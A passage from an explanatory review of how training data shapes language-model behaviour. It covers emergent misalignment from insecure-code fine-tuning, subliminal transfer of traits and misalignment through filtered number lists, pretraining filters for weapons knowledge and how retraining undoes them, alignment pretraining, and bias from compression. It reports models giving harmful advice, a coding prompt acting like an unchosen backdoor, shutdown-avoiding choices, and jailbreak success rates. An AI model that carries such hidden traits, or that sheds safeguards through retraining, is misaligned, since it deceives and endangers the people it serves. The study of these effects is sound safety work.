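A security scanner would have given the same results for the original answers and the educational ones, because the code was identical. To tell the datasets apart, a reviewer had to read each answer together with its request and notice that most users in the original dataset had not asked for a flaw. Even then, the reviewer would naturally have predicted only that the model would write bad code, and tests on programming tasks would have seemed to confirm this. Its other harmful traits appeared only when it was asked about subjects other than programming.

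Mixing in good data can make the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed the standard tests regardless of the proportions. But when its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) concerned coding, it gave more harmful answers the more insecure code it had learned from, so the coding prompt worked much like a backdoor trigger that nobody had chosen.

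### A villain from the pretraining text

The leading explanation is that the fine-tuned model imitates a character. Pretraining text contains many characters, including villains, and a model learns to write like any of them. Later training makes it write as a helpful assistant. An answer with an unrequested security flaw is more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on thousands of such answers can make the model write as the malicious character on every subject. The educational control fits this explanation, since a helpful teacher would also supply insecure code on request.

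In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these down into 2.1 million features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. They picked out the 1,000 features that had increased most after fine-tuning on bad answers. Then they added each one to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, and checked whether it gave harmful answers.

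Ten features most strongly controlled the behavior. Adding the most effective one, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers. Subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less harmful. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, mentions of a "bad boy persona" appeared in the thinking that some reasoning models write out before answering.

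Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for data reviewers because they are most likely to miss subtle errors.

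*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence for the character account. The researchers fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on bad medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Steering with one of these features made 62% of answers misaligned in a model fine-tuned only on good advice. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the rate to about 1% in some misaligned models. Most candidate features had no effect, but as a group they had more effect than features picked at random.

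*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a rival explanation, based on another GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the same insecure code. It argues that fine-tuning broke the controls developers add after pretraining, so the model returned to its default behavior. Two findings count against this. Wang and colleagues produced just as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had fewer controls to lose. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that their misaligned model answered harmless questions harmfully but handled openly harmful requests much as before. If the model had only lost its controls, it should have complied with more of the harmful requests.

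A weaker form of the rival explanation could still be true, because even the version without refusal training had learned to act as an assistant. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, since supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods.

### How robust the effect is

Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers, usually using another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded the same answers in several ways and found between 3.7% and 12.9% misaligned, depending on the grader and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on statements of unpopular artistic taste, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from unusual data in general, so a rate of a few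 percent is weak evidence that harmful content caused the misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues provide better controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, and for 12 of these datasets they also trained a model on the same requests with good answers. The models trained on good answers showed almost no increase in harmful behavior. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful behavior could still differ greatly in what they did wrong, for example in how much they deceived or discriminated, and a single pass mark for misalignment would hide those differences.

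Attempts to repair misaligned models have not held up as well. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to repair it and protect it from further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. A reviewer who checked only whether the advice was sound would have missed the difference in length.

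### Numbers from a model that likes owls

Companies often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. This process, called distillation, can produce a cheaper model with similar abilities. They may filter out undesirable outputs first. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) tested whether this filtering is enough.

The researchers gave a model a system prompt telling it to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded anything that was not a number in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

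The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. This control matters because training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers about animals.

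Harmful traits also passed from teachers to students. A student trained on numbers written by a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student trained on it still became misaligned, unlike students of ordinary teachers.

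Cloud and colleagues read many examples from the data to look for signs of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the examples, with and without samples to learn from, but neither method detected the traits reliably. The traits also usually failed to pass between different models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed another copy of that model but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier model. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode, it should have mattered much less which model was trained on them.

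### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher's weights then change slightly, by Δ_T. If the student takes one small enough training step toward reproducing the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever, that step moves it toward the teacher. In symbols, if Δ_S is the change in the student's weights, then

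Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. A positive total means the teacher and student have moved in broadly the same direction. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for those inputs, the student has nothing to learn from them and the total is zero.

The reasoning is short if the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by

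Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJΔ_T

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. It follows that Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η|JΔ_T|², and a square cannot be negative.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can travel this way. Its output on number questions is a + 2b, and its score for owls is a. Both teacher and student start with a = 0 and b = 0. Someone raises the teacher's a to 0.1 to make it favor owls, which also changes its number output from 0 to 0.1. The student now trains on the number output alone, with η = 0.1:

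change in (a, b) = 0.1 × (0.1 − 0) × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02)

The student's owl score has risen from 0 to 0.01, although the student never saw a question about owls. If the student had started with b = 0.2, its number output would have been 0.4, higher than the teacher's. The same training would have changed its weights by (−0.03, −0.06) and lowered its owl score.

The theorem covers one small training step, while fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't show how far the student will move or whether its answers will change noticeably.

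### What later experiments changed

Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in some open models but not in Llama 3.1. It also disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

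The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%, so a tester who left out the prompt could easily have missed the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a teacher model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's outputs. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the number sequences used for training, the student learned almost nothing about the animal. Different models represent the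 same animal with different vectors, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

Transfer is rare, but it does occur. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted a transfer when a student favored the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

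| What teacher and student shared | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights therefore make transfer much stronger but are not essential. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they adjusted all of a model's weights, so it is not just a product of LoRA. Teachers and students from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a method developers increasingly use, instead of from finished lists of numbers. But these experiments mostly involved small models and simple preferences, and some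 of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

A data reviewer has no reason to prefer an ordinary model's numbers to the owl teacher's, and the filters that developers use to keep dangerous subjects out of pretraining text don't work on a list of numbers. The useful information is in records of which model generated the numbers, which model it was developed from, what instructions it had, and what it was trained on. Tang and colleagues found that even two teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.

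Statistical checks can sometimes reveal problems that reading the data does not. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's number lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so someone who compared these frequencies with an ordinary model's might have become suspicious, though they couldn't have told which animal was involved. In a second family of models, the random lists preserved only 5% to 36%, and in similar experiments on larger chatbots, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

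A developer who knows where the data came from can test the teacher before using its outputs, or choose a teacher unrelated to the student. Both precautions can fail, since a misaligned teacher may behave well during tests and some traits pass even between unrelated models. Testing the student can also miss changes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that in 53 of 56 students that had learned only from numbers, the internal representations of unrelated pictures had become more similar to that of the teacher's favorite animal, color or other subject. Students also shifted toward a subject when their teacher hated it. Yet students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favorite animal, so a tester who only asked about favorites would have missed the change.

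### Tracing behavior back to training examples

If engineers can't predict a trait by reading the training data, they can try working backward from the trait to the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two approaches. One searches the data for passages that match the model's output word for word, which is useless when a model has learned to like owls from training on numbers. The other estimates how each training example changed the model's weights.

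Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Follow the Gradient*. They calculate the gradient of each training example, meaning the direction in which training on it would push the weights, and do the same for some of the model's harmful answers. An example scores highly if its gradient is similar to those of the harmful answers. A line of code that gives every user full access to a file can therefore score as similar to advice to rob a bank, although the two share no words.

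The researchers tested this on the 6,000 insecure examples from the original experiment and 6,000 matching secure ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing would give 50%. The method reached 60.4% with a misaligned Qwen model and 86.5% with a misaligned Mistral model.

Suppose a developer used these scores to discard half of the 12,000 examples. If the scores for both kinds of code followed bell curves of equal width, filtering with the Qwen scores would remove about 57% of the insecure examples and leave about 2,600. Filtering with the Mistral scores would remove about 78% and leave about 1,300. Both remainders are well above the 500 insecure examples that had little effect on GPT-4o. The scores also came from models that were already misaligned, so this test shows that the method can help investigate a known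 failure, but not that it can prevent one.

Reddy and colleagues then tried prevention by filtering Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, before training. They scored every example against a collection of unsafe answers, which took about an hour on eight powerful chips, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. For comparison, they had a language model read the examples and remove the 20% it considered least safe. They then trained small models on each version of the dataset and attacked the models with text designed to make them comply with harmful requests.

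| Model | Attacks that worked: full dataset | After a language model chose what to remove | After gradients chose what to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Judging the examples by their content achieved almost nothing, while judging them by their effect on the weights helped all three models and left their other abilities largely intact. This gradient method removed many examples with error messages from failed programs and many arithmetic word problems, which few reviewers would have thought dangerous. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown these features cause harm. The method also requires samples of the harm in advance, so it can't be used to search for a trait that nobody has thought of.

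Tracing can also lead to the wrong documents. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination, which seemed to support the character account. Models fine-tuned on those pages did not reliably become misaligned, but models fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Something in the form or wording of the generated answers mattered as well as the subject, and the researchers discovered this only by training models on both.

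## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training text

Nobody could have picked out the owl teacher's number lists by reading them. Text that teaches dangerous facts is easier to find, because a document that explains a laboratory technique has to mention it. Several research groups have therefore removed text on dangerous subjects before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that developers can make a model safer by changing its training data.

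The approach matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that offers a model only as an online service can screen requests and answers. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### A two-stage filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining dataset. They came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used facts that are related to such threats but harmless in themselves. The filter had two stages:

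1. **Blocklist.** A program searches every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program discards those that score above a threshold.

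The blocklist is ordinary software, so a code reviewer can predict exactly which documents it will catch. Some of them are harmless, such as a news story that happens to use two of the terms, and the classifier is meant to keep those in the training text. Since the classifier is a trained model, someone has to test it on labeled documents to find out how well it works.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training:

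2.62 × 10²⁰ operations ÷ 3.14 × 10²² operations ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83%

About 70% of this went into preparing the filter, mostly generating and labeling examples for the classifier. That work doesn't have to grow with the dataset, so its share could be smaller for a larger model.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more specialized and instructive text. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so every model learned from the same amount of text.

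The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with an existing multiple-choice test, but found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a version that never shows the model the choices together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one.

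| Filter for the first 500 billion tokens | Filter for the last 50 billion | Dangerous knowledge: multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge: answers scored separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
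| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering had a weaker effect on the multiple-choice results, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones scored 9 to 12 points above it. Filtering therefore removed between a third and a half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of the subject.

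The models' general ability hardly changed, but the filters removed a lot of harmless text. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage of training. When the researchers discarded only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to contain the unwanted knowledge, they removed 0.94%, so most of what the blocklist removed was probably ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that this may affect the models in ways that standard tests don't show.

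### How long the ignorance lasted

For comparison, the researchers applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This form of fine-tuning scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise. It did about as well as filtering on the original tests.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. According to the researchers, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the ones they tested. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models did not regain the removed knowledge. A company that adapted an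 open model for its own work could therefore remove a circuit-breaking safeguard by accident.

This is probably because fine-tuning mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a little more training can bring it back, whereas a model trained on filtered text has to learn the subject from the beginning.

The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good training material to be harder than running the steps. The test and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

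Later studies differ on how well this protection lasts. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, strengthened it by interrupting pretraining on filtered text with steps that push the weights away from predicting medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering could be reversed relatively easily in the models it studied, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of model will hold for another.

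### Dangerous text supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Search tools can also supply text to a model, although a person who can find the text that way may not need the model.

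Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied text, so it works well with filtering. No combination the researchers tested withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien has warned that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

The same weakness could be useful in a model offered only online. A provider could keep the specialized knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only for approved scientists.

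### Removing less of the useful science

One way to keep harmless text is to filter parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. One document in their data is about growing vegetables in water but has a single sentence that mentions the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can hide just the medical words.

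They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model with token filtering, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered one. With document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

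To test whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still recognize questions it should refuse, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After the strictest token filtering, a model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. A model trained after document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that token filtering makes medical words look unfamiliar, which is enough to trigger a refusal. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would find it hard to make them answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

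Another approach keeps the dangerous text but confines what the model learns from it to weights that developers can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and found that the approach worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion weights. These tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method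 to separate them.

### When some bad text helps

Removing offensive text can have the opposite effect from removing dangerous facts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, a forum notorious for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores on one of their two tests, where lower is better.

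| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on toxic text started out worse but was easier to correct. Weak steering left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary text, so that row is the fairest comparison. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan data. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again.

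The researchers explain this by how a model represents ideas. If each idea corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations, with length 1, the entanglement of toxicity is its largest overlap with any other idea:

entanglement = largest value of |v_toxicity · v_other|

If the entanglement is 0.8, steering the activations 10 units away from toxicity also shifts some unrelated idea by 8 units. At 0.4, the shift would be only 4 units, so the developer could steer harder with less damage. In a very small artificial model, the entanglement of a rare kind of data fell as the researchers added more of it.

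O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile these results with their own by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents has little else to learn the facts from. Rudeness is a tendency that requires no special knowledge, and a model may have to recognize it to avoid it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judges that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. The distinction fits most of the evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it by filtering facts and tendencies from the same dataset.

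### Adding commentary and good examples

If a model needs to recognize bad behavior, developers can explain that behavior in the training text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite harmful web text into explanations of the risks, producing more than 100 billion tokens.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that face a tempting bad option and choose a good one. These made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then tested models with 6.9 billion weights on short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as avoiding a shutdown.

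| Pretraining text | Harmful choices: scenarios used to write the added documents | Harmful choices: other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because the added documents did not cover those scenarios. Good examples helped much more than filtering, which had removed about 9% of the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the model with good examples still made harmful choices 9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which fits the finding about 4chan.

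The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only near the end of pretraining, so the method would take less compute to try. But they measured the benefit by having models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning.

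In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show why making every document safe may not be enough. They invented a world of drugs and their effects, in which a model may say what a drug does but must not say which drug would cause a given harm. A model that learned only the permitted facts, including harmful side effects, could still work backward from them to find which drug would cause a given harm. Attacks designed to get around its refusals succeeded 31% to 43% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated the problem but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

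The researchers' own solution was to insert a short comment after about every hundred words of training text, labeling the preceding passage safe or unsafe. The model learned to label its own output in the same way and to stop after labeling a passage unsafe. Attacks then succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, and the model answered 75% of safe questions correctly. The comments also made a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on real web text, more resistant to attack. A reviewer checking the invented facts one by one would have approved them all, and only tests of the finished model showed what it could infer.

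### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic has published the most informative of the leading laboratories' accounts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company calls this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%:

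(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Ordinary abilities did not decline significantly. The absolute change is small, however, and the unfiltered model was not far above guessing to begin with.

The experiment also showed that a filter's accuracy in tests can be misleading. The most accurate classifier in preliminary tests was a large model following written instructions. But when the researchers added it to their chosen filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web pages were too different from the test documents, which language models had written. Anthropic now calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because a company that wants one version of a model for virologists and another for everyone else has to train both.

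OpenAI's statements are shorter. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the document that accompanied OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, which describes "reusing the CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) pre-training filters from GPT-4o". In 2026, OpenAI wrote that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes part of that model's better behavior to changes in the pretraining data, but its section on training data has only one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose given there is reducing personal information. The company's summary of the model's training content for the EU also mentions "safety filtering".

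Other developers may use "safety filtering" to mean something else. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data under the term, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that the companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. Outsiders can test the finished model, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. Retraining the model can help distinguish the two. Outsiders can do this with an open-weight model but need the company's cooperation for a closed one.

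## Cases where the data were not at fault

A model can become less fair, give worse answers or acquire a backdoor even when its training data don't change. These cases count against the view that evidence of safety must come mainly from the data, because a reviewer could correctly approve every training example and still miss the fault.

### Hooker's argument about bias

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that design choices contribute to the harm from biased models, contrary to the common belief that such models merely reflect biased datasets. Her examples include the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. This limit can reduce accuracy, mainly for people who resemble few others in the data.

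She also argues that changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarizes her two conditions for fixing bias through the data. Developers must know in advance which traits are involved in the harm and have complete, reliable labels for those traits, but in practice they rarely have both.

The experiments behind this argument concern compression, which makes a model small enough for a phone or cheaper to run. Pruning removes many of the weights, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to make sure any differences weren't due to chance. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%.

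The errors changed more than this suggests. The pruned rates below follow from the relative increases that the researchers report.

| Error | Men: full model | Men: pruned | Women: full model | Women: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling someone blond who isn't | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Missing someone who is blond | 62.65% | 67.9% | 19.09% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the top row, where the rate rose by 49.54% for men and only 6.32% for women. For older men it doubled, from 1.12% to 2.26%. They link this to how few of the training images showed blond men: 0.85%, compared with 14% for blond women.

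The bottom row shows that pruning made the models miss more blond people of both sexes, with a larger increase for women. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex. Pruning therefore harmed the sexes unevenly, but which sex it harmed more depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam.

### Whether better data would have helped

Before pruning, the model already missed 62.65% of blond men, far more than pruning added. The shortage of blond men in the training images probably explains much of this, so someone who holds the data-first view can argue that a better dataset would have prevented most of the harm.

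*Prune Responsibly* (2020) partly supports this reply. It tested how the makeup of a dataset affects pruned models and found that performance fell most on classes with few examples, so more pictures of blond men might have reduced both the original gap and the extra damage. But performance also fell more on complex classes, and balancing the number of examples in each class would not reduce that complexity.

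The problem with blond men can be attributed to both the data and the pruning, because an engineer could have collected more pictures or pruned less. Removing half of the weights left average accuracy at 94.81%, slightly higher than before. Pruning less would have been much quicker than collecting photographs of thousands of blond men.

Someone reviewing the data could have found the shortage, but not how the pruned model would respond to it. A code reviewer would have seen the instruction to remove 95% of the weights and could have asked for separate tests on each group. Those tests require a record of each person's group, which most collections of photographs lack.

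Hooker and colleagues suggest having a person look through the images on which pruned and full models disagree to see who is in them, which doesn't require labels for the whole collection. At 95% pruning, the majority answer of the 30 pruned models differed from that of 30 full ones on 5,057 images. Such images were hard for the full models too, which got only about half of them right, and they contained a disproportionate number of people with rare attributes.

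### Compressed language models

Developers often quantize language models to run them on cheaper hardware, and the rounding this involves can change a model's decisions. For example, a computer that could store only whole numbers might round the 5.5 in South's loan model to 6. The model would then refuse customers who earn between 5.5 and 6 times their repayment, while everyone else would get the same answer as before.

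Quantization changes a language model's answers mainly when the model was unsure of them. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. Quantization changed 10% to 20% of the answers that the models had been very unsure of, and usually less than 2% of their confident answers.

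On one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score, because the switches in each direction roughly canceled out. The effect on particular groups could be large. In one quantized model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%, and in another, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%. Across all the models, the changes for these groups averaged only −1.1% and +1.6%. The extremes come from a very large number of comparisons, so some would probably be large by chance.

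The degree of compression mattered more than the size of the model. Storing each weight in 8 bits, which allows 256 different values, significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores. Storing it in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, changed 9% to 13%, depending on the method.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found a milder pattern. Quantization slightly increased stereotyping and unfair decisions in generated text, reduced toxicity, and mostly did not widen the gaps between groups. The effect varied a great deal between models. On questions that could not be answered from the given text, one method raised a Llama model's stereotyping score from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4 bits and to 13.0 with 3 bits. The same method left a Qwen model at 2.2 even with 3 bits. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of a different model.

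Hooker's explanation, that compression loses what is rare, doesn't fully apply to language models. Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tried 11 compression methods on three models and found that the models lost a larger proportion of common knowledge than of rare knowledge. The compressed models often remained confident in their new wrong answers. Like Hua and colleagues, Wu and Semenova found that average bias scores stayed stable while the scores for different groups shifted in opposite directions.

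Compression can also introduce new data, because some methods run the model on a small "calibration" dataset to decide which parts it can do without. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares the damage compression does in English and in other languages across 40 combinations of model and task. The damage was significantly worse outside English in nine, and eight of those involved the same task, where the average gap was 22.7 percentage points. The calibration text was at least 68.2% English, which may have contributed, but there were also more ways to fail the task in other languages. Someone reviewing the data for a compressed model should ask for the calibration set as well as the training set.

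### A speech recognizer that improved on average

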